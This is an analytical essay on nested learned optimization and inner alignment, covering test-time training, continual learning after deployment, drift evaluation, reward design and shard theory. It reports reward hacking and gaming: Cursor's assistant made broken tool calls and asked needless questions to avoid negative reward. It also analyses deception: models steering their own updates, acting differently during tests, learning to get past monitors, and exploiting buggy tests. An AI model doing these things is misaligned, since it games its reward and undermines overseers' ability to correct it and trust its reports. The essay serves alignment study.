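A more telling test would give the network a role whose interests conflict with the suspected goal. Suppose developers train a model by reinforcement learning to sell cars at high prices, then ask it to play the buyer. It should bargain the price down if it simulates characters, but bargain poorly if the network itself aims at high prices. Habits learned from selling could also make it a poor buyer, so researchers would have to block the habitual tactics and see whether the buyer finds new ways to push the price up. Passing the test by bargaining well would prove less than failing it, since the network might have learned the goal of winning for whichever side it plays.

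Looking for a router requires a different approach, which is to test whether the model has switched characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could do this by having Alice lie or by switching to Bob, who would be telling the truth. To tell which happened, a user could ask in the same message about another event of 2024, which Alice could answer but Bob could not. Internal features associated with lying should also be active only if Alice is the one responding.

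Such tests would be most useful if researchers repeated them at several points in a long reinforcement learning run. A commenter on *the persona selection model* pointed to a forecast in which reinforcement learning begins to dominate once it uses more computation than pretraining. Marks and colleagues did not have the impression that their account became less accurate during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they think it could in future. OpenAI found that a model came to favour the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on, but the experiment does not show whether the network seeks reward or has learned to play a character who cares about grades.

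## Models that keep learning after deployment

Developers usually finish shaping a model's character before they release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. The 2019 account of inner alignment relies on the freezing step. In its standard case, the base optimizer stops when training ends, and from then on the base objective affects behaviour only through the model that training selected.

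If a model keeps learning after release, a further process shapes it, with its own signal and perhaps its own objective.

| Kind of update | What changes | Signal | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-time training on text | Some of the weights | Error in predicting the current input | Until the input ends |
| Reinforcement learning on one problem | A small set of added weights | Score on that problem | For work on that problem |
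| Memory blocks with different rates | Several groups of weights | Usually prediction error | Longer for the slower blocks |
| Training on users' reactions | The model's weights | Rewards that the developer derives from those reactions | Into later versions |
| Written memory | Notes that the model rereads | No fixed loss | Until someone edits or deletes the notes |

*Fast weights* are weights that change while a model processes an input. In most current designs they reset to their starting values afterwards, so any changes they make to the model's behaviour within one document don't carry over to the next.

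### Training on the current input

A transformer with full attention looks back at every earlier token each time it predicts a new one, which becomes expensive in long documents. Test-time training instead compresses the document into some of the weights:

1. The model predicts a token from the text before it and compares the prediction with the token that actually follows. This is *self-supervised* learning, because the text supplies the right answers.
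2. It takes a gradient step on some of its weights to reduce the error.
3. It repeats this through the document, then uses the updated weights to predict what comes next.
4. For a new document, it goes back to the initial weights.

Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, trained the initial weights so that these steps would work well. In their simplest version, the network $f$ sees only the previous token. Write $x_t$ for the tokens, $W_0$ for the initial weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $\text{CE}$ for cross-entropy, the usual prediction loss. The inner loop is

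$$\ell_t(W) = \text{CE}\big(f(x_{t-1}; W),\, x_t\big), \qquad W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\nabla \ell_t(W_{t-1}),$$

and the outer loop chooses

$$W_0^* = \arg\min_{W_0}\ \mathbb{E}_X\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell_t(W_{t-1})\Big],$$

where $X$ is a training document of $T$ tokens. Each loss in the sum depends on $W_{t-1}$, the weights after the earlier steps, so the outer loop scores the initial weights by what they turn into. Ordinary pretraining would use $\ell_t(W_0)$ throughout, as if the weights were never going to change.

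Training that anticipates feedback can do much better than training that ignores it. In the earlier game of guessing a number that is either 2 or 10, suppose feedback moves the guess all the way to the number if it is 10, but only halfway if it is 2. Training that ignores the feedback starts the learner at 6, so it finishes at 10 or 4, with an average squared error of 2. Training that anticipates the feedback starts it at 2, so it finishes with no error in either case. In a small language experiment, Tandon and colleagues found that test-time training did only slightly better than a network with no memory when it started from ordinary initial weights, but nearly matched full attention when it started from weights produced by the two-loop method.

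Tandon and colleagues' full system combines test-time training with attention to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens, and takes one gradient step for about every thousand tokens. It updates only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, in the last quarter of the network. Each block in that quarter also has a second feed-forward layer that stays fixed, to protect what the model learned in pretraining. They trained models of up to 3 billion parameters, the largest on 164 billion tokens. With 128,000 tokens of context, the largest model predicted text better than a transformer with full attention and ran 2.7 times as fast. But it was poor at exact recall. When asked for a pass key hidden in a text of that length, it scored 6%, compared with 99% for full attention.

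Here the inner and outer loops use the same loss, which the designers wrote. Earlier methods gave each layer its own loss, with targets learned by the outer loop. Replacing those losses with next-token prediction reduced the final loss from 2.819 to 2.806 in a 760-million-parameter model, so in this case the more transparent objective also worked better. But a transparent objective does not guarantee good behaviour. Fine-tuning on bad advice can strengthen a bad character, and gradient steps on a long document full of bad advice could conceivably do the same until the weights reset.

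Once the model has written enough to fill a batch, it also trains on its own output. Its loss therefore includes text that it can influence, unlike the loss for the transformers that fitted number sequences. In principle, the model could reduce its later losses by writing predictable text, but the outer loop does not reward this because its training sequences come from existing documents.

### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

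A model can also learn from rewards at test time. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) further trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on one scientific or engineering problem at a time. At each of 50 steps, the model made 512 attempts, often starting from one of its better earlier solutions, and a gradient step then made high-scoring attempts more likely. A run cost about $500.

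Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that does well on average, but here a single excellent solution is enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore maximized

$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big],$$

where $s$ is the starting solution, $a$ an attempt and $R$ its reward. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the best attempts. Suppose a cautious policy always earns 1, while a bold one earns 2 a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. The cautious policy has the higher average, 1 against 0.2, and it also wins at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 5$ it scores 5.0 and the bold one 7.7. The method adjusts $\beta$ during training, because a value that is too large early on makes training unstable.

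By January 2026, the method had set records on most of the problems Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried. One of its programs for an H100 graphics processor ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. The method also improved the best known bound for one of Paul Erdős's problems from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

The objective in these runs comes from the problem, not from the original training of gpt-oss-120b. The trained policy is only a means to a solution, so it can fail most of the time, and people can check the program or mathematical construction it finds without trusting the policy. That protection is lost if someone keeps using the updated weights for other work.

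For the many problems that have no automatic score, *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes methods that sample many answers and reward the most common one. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, this majority voting rewards the error and makes it more frequent. The designers write the voting rule, but the answers it rewards depend on what the model already tends to answer. The survey concludes that reinforcement learning at test time is most reliable when the reward stays correlated with correctness.

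### Memory at several speeds

The fast weights in these systems either change or stay fixed. Hope, the model Behrouz and colleagues built on their nested-learning formalism, has a range of update speeds in between. It replaces the usual feed-forward layer with a chain of blocks, each updating after a different number of tokens. One block might change every 500 tokens and another every 2,000. A fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while a slow block keeps information longer and can help restore what a fast one has lost.

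Whether the blocks form nested loops depends on the variant. In one variant, each block learns the starting state of the next faster block, so it acts as an outer loop for that block. The faster block returns to its starting state when its stretch of text ends. In another variant, the slowest process sets all the starting states directly, so the blocks are closer to parallel loops than to a nested chain.

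A 1.3-billion-parameter version of Hope averaged 58.0% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a transformer. Transformers were still better at recalling details from short contexts. To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues adapted an existing model to use the memory blocks and had it learn to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Ordinary in-context learning lost most of its ability to translate them. A version with three extra memory levels nearly matched the results in-context learning had achieved on each language separately. After fine-tuning, Hope also maintained its performance on a reading test with contexts of up to 10 million tokens.

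Another part of Hope generates the targets and learning rates for its own updates. The designers chose squared error as the loss, but the target values depend on what the system has already learned. When Behrouz and colleagues held the component that produces these values fixed, average accuracy fell from 58.1% to 55.1%, a bigger drop than when they removed the chain of memory blocks. Letting a model set its own learning targets may therefore improve performance but leave developers knowing less about those targets.

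Behrouz and colleagues regard test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because what the model learns disappears with the context. They also argue that a system that learns continually has no clear division between training and use. For alignment, it is important to know which changes survive a reset.

### Updates that last

Cursor trains its coding assistant, Composer, on the behaviour of real users and can release a new checkpoint every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, Cursor described this system in March 2026, and its training signals include whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up. Cursor says it uses live interactions because users are much harder to simulate than computers.

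According to a summary on daily.dev, Cursor reported that users kept 2.28% more of the assistant's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both are failures of the deployment reward, which scored these behaviors higher than the work users wanted. They could have arisen even if the model's original goals had perfectly matched its original training.

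If a model receives lasting updates after deployment, the base objective continues to matter. Suppose the maze agent that learned to seek red things moves to mazes with blue doors, and training continues with the same reward. The agent now loses reward whenever it goes to a red object, so gradient descent can correct a goal that earned the same reward as the right one when the doors were red. If the agent's new operator rewards speed instead, training may replace the goal of reaching doors even in an agent that had learned it perfectly.

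Continual updates also change the incentives of a deceptively aligned model. Such a model may always expect further modification, which gives it a reason to keep behaving well. It also has a reason to influence the updates, for example by steering towards experiences that would reinforce its present goals. Developers have more time to find the problem, but the model can keep influencing its training during that time.

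Written memory can also carry changes from one session to the next. Coding agents already reread files of instructions and lessons that they or their users have saved. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative does not count this as continual learning because the weights stay the same. Someone can delete a harmful note, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

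Written notes can still have large effects. *Study Shows AI Agents Can "Unlearn" Safety* (2025), a secondhand account on a blog, reports that a coding agent's refusals of harmful requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% after it began using its own memory. Written memory also lacks an explicit loss. When the model chooses what to save, its learned criterion for what is worth saving shapes its behavior in later sessions.

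### Three ways for values to change

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 analysis, describes three ways an agent's goals might change during deployment. According to the analysis, all three are much more dangerous when updates can move a model arbitrarily far from the version evaluators tested, and when people cannot read what the model has learned.

The first route is a loss of control over generalization. During post-training, a company can remove tasks that teach bad habits and add examples of good conduct. After release, the agent learns from whatever work people give it. The analysis describes this as a new phase of post-training in which the objective changes to doing well at the assigned job. It compares the agent to people who grow less honest about their time because their employer rewards billable hours. It also cites an experiment in which researchers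 trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI, a task in which success and honesty conflict. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that the effects of such training might spread beyond the task.

The second route is *value systematization*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo's term for when an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Someone with ordinary moral views does this when they become a utilitarian. Suppose an assistant values being helpful, harmless and honest, and keeps facing cases where these conflict. It might decide that one of them always takes priority and save that conclusion. A model without memory would lose the conclusion at the end of the conversation, but a continual learner would carry it into the next one.

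One objection is that an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. According to the analysis, however, choosing a method often involves questioning subgoals, and an agent could come to question its higher goals in the same way. Developers may also encourage this questioning. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, for example, includes the hope that the model will endorse its values after careful reflection. Several other researchers disagree about what triggers systematization, as is acknowledged in the analysis, which includes no experiment demonstrating the process in a deployed agent. The argument explains how a lasting change could happen but is little help in estimating how often it would.

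In this route, the agent's goals guide its reasoning, and the reasoning it stores shapes its later goals. A new value can arise this way even if no reward favours it and no training process selects it, so the route doesn't fit easily into a comparison of objectives at neighbouring levels of optimization.

The third route is the spread of values between instances (separate running copies of a model). If instances share a memory bank or weight updates, a change in one can reach them all. Alex Mallen, whom the analysis cites, argues that a desire for long-term influence is especially likely to spread this way, because an instance with that desire has a motive to pass it on. Some chatbot personas have already persuaded users to post text that recreates them elsewhere, although this depends on human help. Storing an agent's lessons and personality in readable text files makes the agent easier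 to inspect but also easier to copy.

The routes could reinforce one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit while doing a task, turn it into a general principle when it reflects on its work, and then save that principle to a shared memory.

### Repeated character training

Developers have so far been able to apply safety training after a model has learned almost everything else, which the analysis calls a *last-mover advantage*. One proposal would restore this advantage each day by giving the model a small amount of character training before redeployment. The idea comes from a protocol that Jackson and colleagues described in 2026.

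Suppose each day's work moves the model's character one unit further from the intended one, and each night's training removes half of the accumulated drift. The drift left after training settles at 1 unit. If training removes only a tenth, it settles at 9 units. In both cases the drift stays bounded but does not return to zero.

The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the nightly training affects the same behaviour that the work has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites an experiment on a model that had become misaligned after learning to cheat in coding tasks. Further safety training on chat prompts made it look aligned in chat, but it was still misaligned when it acted as an agent. If a company repeated only conversational training every night, drift could likewise keep building up in the model's work as an agent.

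Developers can also be more selective about which updates they apply. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports that training examples with large gradients push a model back towards its pretrained behaviour, while those with moderate gradients let it learn a task with little loss of alignment. Selecting examples this way increased computation by 51%. Developers can instead withhold an update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on. The agent must not learn from the monitor's scores, or the updates will train it to get past the monitor.

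Persistent learning could also help alignment. If an agent misbehaves in a situation that nobody anticipated, developers could retrain it immediately instead of adding another instruction to its prompt. If the agent's memory is readable, monitors can examine it in addition to the agent's reasoning and actions.

### Evaluating a model that changes

A model that trained daily would still need evaluation, but each evaluation would describe only the model as it was when tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative imagines a coding assistant, CodeBot, that refuses to write malware when evaluators test it before release. After release, CodeBot learns from its users. Security researchers teach it more about exploits, and many people who object to its refusals turn out to have legitimate reasons. If it learns from user satisfaction, it will probably refuse less often. User satisfaction can't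 distinguish legitimate users from attackers, because both are pleased when CodeBot complies. After six months, the pre-release report no longer describes the system in use.

More frequent testing helps only up to a point. If the model learns from the tests, it may learn to recognize them and behave more cautiously during tests than at other times. Regulations that treat a model as a product with fixed capacities face a similar difficulty, according to Lawfare. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that testing a model's outputs cannot certify how it will behave after an update.

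Tests can still measure changes that have already happened, if evaluators know how precise the tests are. Kaplan first compared two sets of answers from the same model to see how much they differed by chance. He then fine-tuned two small models on medical advice with varying proportions of harmful examples. Llama 3.1 8B behaved worse as the proportion rose. Qwen3.5-9B, which reasons before it answers, showed no measurable change in behavior until harmful examples made up 90% of the data, although readings of its internal state shifted at lower proportions. With reasoning switched off, Qwen's answers also got steadily worse as the proportion rose.

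Kaplan therefore recommends testing such models with and without reasoning. The study used small models and deliberately harmful data, so its results are weak evidence of how fast a commercial product would drift. But it shows that an update can change a model's dispositions without changing its answers under the default settings.

The Oxford proposals include *drift bounds*, which would require a new evaluation once a model has moved too far from the version that evaluators tested. The choice of reference version matters a great deal because small shifts can accumulate. Suppose a test can detect only shifts of at least three percentage points, and each update causes a shift of half a point in the same direction. Comparing each version with the previous one would never reveal the change, but comparing it with the evaluated version would reveal it after six updates, or 30 hours if a new checkpoint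 appeared every five hours.

The Oxford piece also suggests logging what a model learns and separating the components that hold safety behaviour from those that keep learning, since the same weights currently hold both. Researchers might eventually check whether the mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, but interpretability methods mostly describe fixed networks. In January 2026 the piece said that continual learning at scale had not reached frontier models and was probably still far off. Two months later Cursor described its five-hour cycle, a limited form of continual learning in which each checkpoint stays fixed while people use it. Even this cycle leaves evaluators very little time.

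### A new base objective, a mesa-objective or both

When a loss applied during deployment selects a new version of an optimizer, that loss is a base objective for the new version. The loss is a mesa-objective of the original training only if that training found it and the trained system uses it to choose among options.

Cursor's reward is a new base objective, because the company wrote it and it acts on the model's weights from outside, as the original training did. Training on it follows the original training at the same outermost level and adds no level beneath the network. Assessing inner alignment therefore requires comparing the current model's goals with both the current reward and the earlier one. The rewards that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used are also new base objectives, each for a single problem.

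The system of Tandon and colleagues has a genuine inner loop that minimizes a loss. The outer loop optimized the initial weights for that loss but did not select the loss itself, so the loss is not a mesa-objective in the strict sense. Hope's self-generated targets come closer, because pretraining shaped the process that produces them and they direct how the fast weights change. However, Hope's designers fixed squared error as the criterion, and the fast weights learn a mapping between vectors, which need not be an optimizer.

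The clearest case of both would be an agent that manages its own lasting updates. Suppose it searches its recent experiences for those that would make its successor better at some goal, then trains on them. If the original training produced that goal, the goal is a mesa-objective relative to that training and a base objective relative to the successor. Developers could approve the update algorithm and its loss function and still miss the problem, because the agent would influence its successor through its choice of data.

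## What the six cases share and where they differ

In each of the six cases, one process sets up another that itself learns or optimizes. Beyond that, the cases have little in common. Evolution and learning after deployment each have two rows in the table because each contains two pairs of levels.

| Case | What set the inner objective | Does the outer level keep acting? | What resets inner learning | What the inner objective is about |
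|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained to learn bandits and mazes | Gradient descent, if they have an objective | Only during training | A new task | Rewards in the world |
| Transformers that fit their context | Mostly gradient descent | Only during training | A new context | Fit to past data |
| An optimizer built inside a network (hypothetical) | Another learned optimizer | Possibly, while the network runs | Probably the end of the run | Either |
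| Natural selection and lifetime learning | Natural selection, through innate rewards | Once a generation | Death, apart from culture | Events in the world |
| Innate rewards and a person's goals | Experience, guided by innate rewards | Throughout life | Death | Events in the world |
| Simulated characters | A prompt, or post-training for the Assistant | Only during training | The end of a conversation | Events in a story or in the world |
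| Test-time training on text | The designers | Only during training | The end of a document | Fit to the document |
| Lasting updates after release | The original training, then each update | Yes, sometimes every few hours | Nothing | Events in the world |

The last column matters most for safety because an agent with goals in the world, unlike a model fitted to past tokens, has a reason to change what happens next. Some of the most detailed evidence of learned optimization comes from networks that only fit data, while humans are the best-documented nested optimizers that pursue outcomes.

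An outer level that keeps acting can correct a mismatch once the mismatch lowers the score. But the inner optimizer can also anticipate this correction and act to avoid it, as people do when they avoid a drug so that they will not come to want it.

It also matters whether people wrote the inner objective or a search found it, since developers can read the first kind but have to infer the second.

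Resets are a weaker safeguard than they seem, because they can erase what a system has learned without changing its objective. When a new task begins, a bandit player loses its information about which arm was better, but any objective stored in its weights remains. Ending a conversation does remove the dishonest car dealer's goal, because that goal came from the prompt.

### How gaps combine

Adding up the gaps in a nest requires a way to compare objectives. *An observation about Hubinger et al.'s framework for learned optimization* questions the word "gap" because the base objective scores algorithms, while the mesa-objective scores something more like outputs. One way around this is to pick a set of outcomes and compare how highly each objective rates them.

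The scores that level $k$'s objective gives the outcomes form a vector. Subtracting the average score from each entry and rescaling the result to length 1 gives $u_k$. If the outcomes are equally likely, the correlation between two objectives is the cosine of the angle between their rescaled vectors. A correlation of 1 means an angle of 0°, 0.9 means about 25.8°, and 0 means 90°.

With three levels and neighbours that correlate at 0.9, the outermost and innermost vectors can be at most 25.8° + 25.8° = 51.7° apart. The cosine of that angle is 0.62. They can also coincide, if the second step undoes the first, which gives a correlation of 1. The law of cosines for a sphere, which *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive* (2019) applies to this question, covers everything in between:

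$$\cos\theta_{02} = \cos\theta_{01}\cos\theta_{12} + \sin\theta_{01}\sin\theta_{12}\cos\gamma = 0.81 + 0.19\cos\gamma.$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the objectives of levels $i$ and $j$, and $\gamma$ describes how the two errors are related. If level 2 restores exactly what level 1 left out, $\gamma$ is 0° and the correlation is 1. If level 2 drifts further in the same direction as level 1, $\gamma$ is 180° and the correlation is 0.62. If the errors are uncorrelated, $\gamma$ is 90° and the correlation is 0.81. *When is correlation transitive?* proves that 0.62 and 1 are the exact limits and that the product, here 0.9 × 0.9, is the average when nothing else is known about the three variables.

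More levels widen the range quickly:

| Levels | Lowest correlation between the two ends | With independent errors | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 5 | −0.23 | 0.66 | 1 |

With five levels, every neighbouring pair of objectives can agree closely while outcomes that score well on the innermost objective tend to score badly on the outermost one. To rule out a negative correlation between the innermost and outermost objectives, every neighbouring pair must correlate at more than 0.71 with three levels, 0.87 with four and 0.92 with five.

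*Alignment Problems All the Way Down* compares a nest to a game of telephone, in which the objective becomes less correlated with the base objective at each level. This is right on average if the errors at each level are independent, but in a trained network they may not be. Gradient descent depends only on the final behaviour, so it can keep two errors that cancel each other out in training, much as two wrong objectives did in the third maze of the earlier example. The correlation between the innermost objective and the base objective could be close to 1 in the training situations and much lower elsewhere.

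### What a correlation leaves out

These numbers are only an illustration, because a correlation describes a particular set of outcomes and an optimizer searches for unusual ones. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true objective is to keep total commuting time short, and the reward is average speed. The two correlate well in ordinary traffic. But when the autonomous cars were trained to maximize average speed, they blocked the highway on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true score fell from −2,280 for ordinary driving to −57,380.

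Penalizing the cars for straying from the situations and actions of ordinary driving raised the score to −1,150, better than the score for ordinary driving. The correlation was therefore useful as long as the cars stayed close to the behaviour where it was measured.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that shows how quickly this protection runs out. Let $r$ be the correlation between a proxy and the true objective under some reference behaviour. If new behaviour raises the proxy by $g$, then

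$$\text{true gain} \ \geq\ r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2},$$

where both gains are in standard deviations and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new behaviour departs from the reference. The bound applies only if the new behaviour stays within situations and actions that also occur under the reference behaviour. Outside them the proxy and the true objective can differ by any amount.

The bound applies to a nest if we treat the innermost objective as a proxy for the outermost. Raising the proxy by one standard deviation requires a $\chi^2$ of at least 1. With a correlation of 0.9, the bound guarantees some true gain until $\chi^2$ reaches about 5.3. With 0.62, the lowest correlation for three levels, the limit is about 1.6. With 0.22, the lowest for four, it is 1.05, which leaves almost no room for the behaviour to change beyond that minimum.

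Strong optimization does not always have this effect. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, also measured the distance between reward functions as an angle. They optimized imperfect proxy rewards in many small simulated environments, and in 19.3% of the experiments the true reward first rose and then fell. Wider angles and more optimization made this more likely. In their geometric explanation, the achievable behaviours form a solid with flat faces. Moving towards a higher proxy reward at first raises the true reward too, but when the path reaches a face it has to turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

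Stopping early enough prevented the fall in every case, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The method also needs an upper bound on the angle between the two rewards, which is hard to supply for an objective that nobody has identified.

The angles are also calculated on the assumption that each level's objective is fixed once set. If an outer level kept acting and halved the 51.7° angle, the correlation between the two ends would rise from 0.62 to 0.9. But the outer level can correct only for outcomes that affect its own signal, so it may miss the unusual outcomes that a strong optimizer finds.

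### When a different objective works better

It would be natural to conclude that designers should close every gap. Research on reward design shows why this is wrong for a learner with limited abilities. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, separate the designer's objective, which they call fitness, from the reward that the agent learns from. The *optimal reward* is the one whose learner achieves the highest fitness:

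$$r^* = \arg\max_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big].$$

$A(r)$ is an agent that learns from reward $r$, $E$ is an environment, $h$ is the history of the agent's life there, and $F$ is the fitness of that history. This is again one search inside another. The reward that copies fitness is one of the candidates, so the optimal reward can never do worse than that one and may do better.

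In one experiment, an agent looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and whenever the agent ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent could see a worm only when standing on its square, and it had no record of which corridors it had checked. It planned with a model of the environment that it learned as it went. Fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

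An agent rewarded only for eating ate about 1 worm on average. Its model kept predicting food in places where it had found food before, so it got stuck. An agent that moved at random ate about 61. An agent given the best reward the researchers found ate about 409. That reward gave a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to actions the agent had not recently taken in the same place, which made the agent search the corridors systematically.

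By the 2019 definition, an agent that pursued this reward would be badly misaligned with the designer's objective, because it would seek novelty far more than worms. Yet it served the designer about 400 times better than the agent whose reward matched that objective. Evolution may have produced pain and hunger instead of a desire for fitness for a similar reason.

How much an agent gains from a reward that differs from the designer's objective depends on the agent's limitations. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) repeated the foraging task with an agent that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. At intermediate depths, a different reward helped, sometimes as much as two extra steps of planning would. Once the agent could look eight steps ahead, far enough to reach a worm from anywhere, the designer's own objective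 worked perfectly, so no other reward could beat it.

A useful gap can therefore become a fault as a system grows more capable. If the corridor-searching agent gained the ability to see worms and plan a route to them, its old reward would probably still send it wandering, and the designer would need to change that reward. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), Sorg, Lewis and Singh developed a method that adjusts an agent's reward during its lifetime to improve its performance on the designer's objective. This works when the designer can write down both objectives, as in these experiments. Training can produce a similar compensating goal inside a network, but then nobody knows there is a goal to update.

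### Which outer objective to defer to

Another way to deal with gaps is to build an inner optimizer that has no fixed goal of its own and adopts whatever the outer objective is. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) calls a mesa-optimizer *corrigibly aligned* if its objective points to the base objective in this way. When there are more than two levels, "the outer objective" is ambiguous. In the chain from natural selection to people to gradient descent to a trained model, it could mean genetic fitness, the developers' purposes or the training loss.

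A level's position among the nested optimizers does not determine whether a model should defer to it. If the model deferred to the nearest level, it would pursue its own reward signal, much as a hedonist pursues pleasure, and could have a reason to tamper with the signal. If it deferred to the outermost level, it would serve natural selection. The developers' purposes lie between these two levels, and they are the right target because they belong to the developers.

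Even a single training process can produce systems with different targets. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* uses *fitness-seeker* for a system that seeks influence over how the deployed AI behaves, or a close cause of that influence, such as reward. It distinguishes fitness-seekers from schemers, which want some consequence of that influence, and from systems with a mixture of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. All three can do equally well in training.

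Suppose a coding agent's reward depends on passing tests. In one episode, the developers tell it that a bug makes the tests accept any program, and that they will not use this episode's reward to update the model. An agent that wants to pass tests can exploit the bug, and so can one that wants to collect reward. An agent that wants influence over the deployed model gains nothing from the reward, whether or not it exploits the bug. An agent that wants what the developers want writes a working program. In ordinary episodes with sound tests, all four agents write working programs, so training does not favor the one that wants what the developers want.

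If a model keeps learning after deployment, an instruction to respect its training objective could also reasonably mean either the reward that first trained it or the one training it now. Developers would do better to specify whose wishes count and to train on cases where the possible targets conflict. They would still have to decide what happens when a company and its users want different things.

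### Adjacent levels or only the two ends

Critics of analysis by levels can say that only two things matter, what the designers want and what the system ends up doing. The foraging agent is evidence for this view. Comparing its reward with the designer's objective suggests a serious failure, but its worm count shows a success, and the count is the better measure of how well it did its job. The combined correlations also support the critics, because two large gaps can cancel out and several small ones can add up to a disaster. A list of the gaps between adjacent levels therefore cannot establish whether a system is safe.

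A commenter on *Formal inner alignment prospectus* argues that most apparent inner alignment failures are really outer failures or ordinary failures to generalize. In the commenter's example, people ask a model to predict the actions of a hostile Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate anyone relying on such predictions. He controls the answer if the model predicts him correctly, and otherwise the model has simply made a wrong prediction. Neither outcome requires a mismatch between two objectives. The commenter would keep the term "inner alignment" for cases where someone manipulates an imperfect search inside the model.

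This is a good argument against calling every failure a mesa-optimization failure, and it fits the many cases in which nobody has shown that a network has an inner objective. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore inner objectives where they do exist. Designers can observe final behaviour only in situations that have already occurred, but they mostly want to know what will happen in new ones. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very similar behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motivation behind it. A designer who knows that the foraging agent mostly seeks novelty has reason to expect trouble when it gains better sight, but would have none from knowing only that it eats 409 worms.

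A system should therefore be judged by how well its final behaviour matches the designers' intentions, and analysis by levels should be used to predict its behaviour and repair it. For that purpose, inner alignment has to be defined relative to a pair of levels, because "the system is inner-misaligned" has no definite meaning in a nest until someone says which objective departs from which. The two levels need not be adjacent. Comparing the innermost objective with the designers' intentions shows whether errors have cancelled or accumulated, while comparing adjacent levels shows which process introduced them.

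The distinction between base and mesa-objectives is worth applying in only some of the six cases. It helps most when the inner objective is about the world, was selected by a search, and persists. It adds little for a momentum term, or for fast weights that minimize a loss the designers wrote and are discarded after the document. It is hard to apply mainly because researchers know the inner objectives of a few small networks but hardly ever those of a large one. For a current language model, a claim about the gap between the objectives at two inner levels is usually a hypothesis, and its value depends on whether it leads to a test that researchers would not have thought of from the model's overall behaviour.

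## Shard theory and the regress of objectives

Comparing levels in pairs assumes that each level has an objective. According to *shard theory*, a trained agent does not usually have a single objective, and its values are many separate influences on its decisions, each formed by past rewards and active only in certain situations. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed the theory in 2022 as an account of human values, and they and others have since applied it to AI. If the theory is right, nested learners might not have a chain of objectives that must match.

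Each such influence is a *shard*. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives an example. Someone sees a friend smile, which triggers a reward in the brain. *Credit assignment*, the part of learning that determines what to change after a reward, then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After enough repetition, the person has a lasting inclination to seek out friends.

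### How rewards form shards

David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes the process in a baby that likes lollipops. With a later step from Pope and Turner's account, it goes roughly like this:

1. The baby happens to grab a red lollipop and put it in its mouth, and the sugar triggers a reward.
2. Credit assignment strengthens the computations that contributed, such as reaching for a red disk in the centre of view.
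3. Those computations run again when another lollipop is visible. If they lead to more sugar, they grow stronger.
4. One day the baby cries, and someone brings a lollipop within reach. The reward now strengthens crying as well as reaching, and the two link into a longer routine.
5. As the baby learns how its world works, its shards begin to respond to concepts such as "juice" and to influence its plans.

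The baby does not need a concept of reward at any step. Turner makes a similar argument about artificial agents in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). REINFORCE, one of the simplest algorithms he discusses, changes the parameters $\theta$ after the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and receives reward $R$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

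Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The reward only scales the size of the step, and the formula doesn't require the agent to represent the reward.

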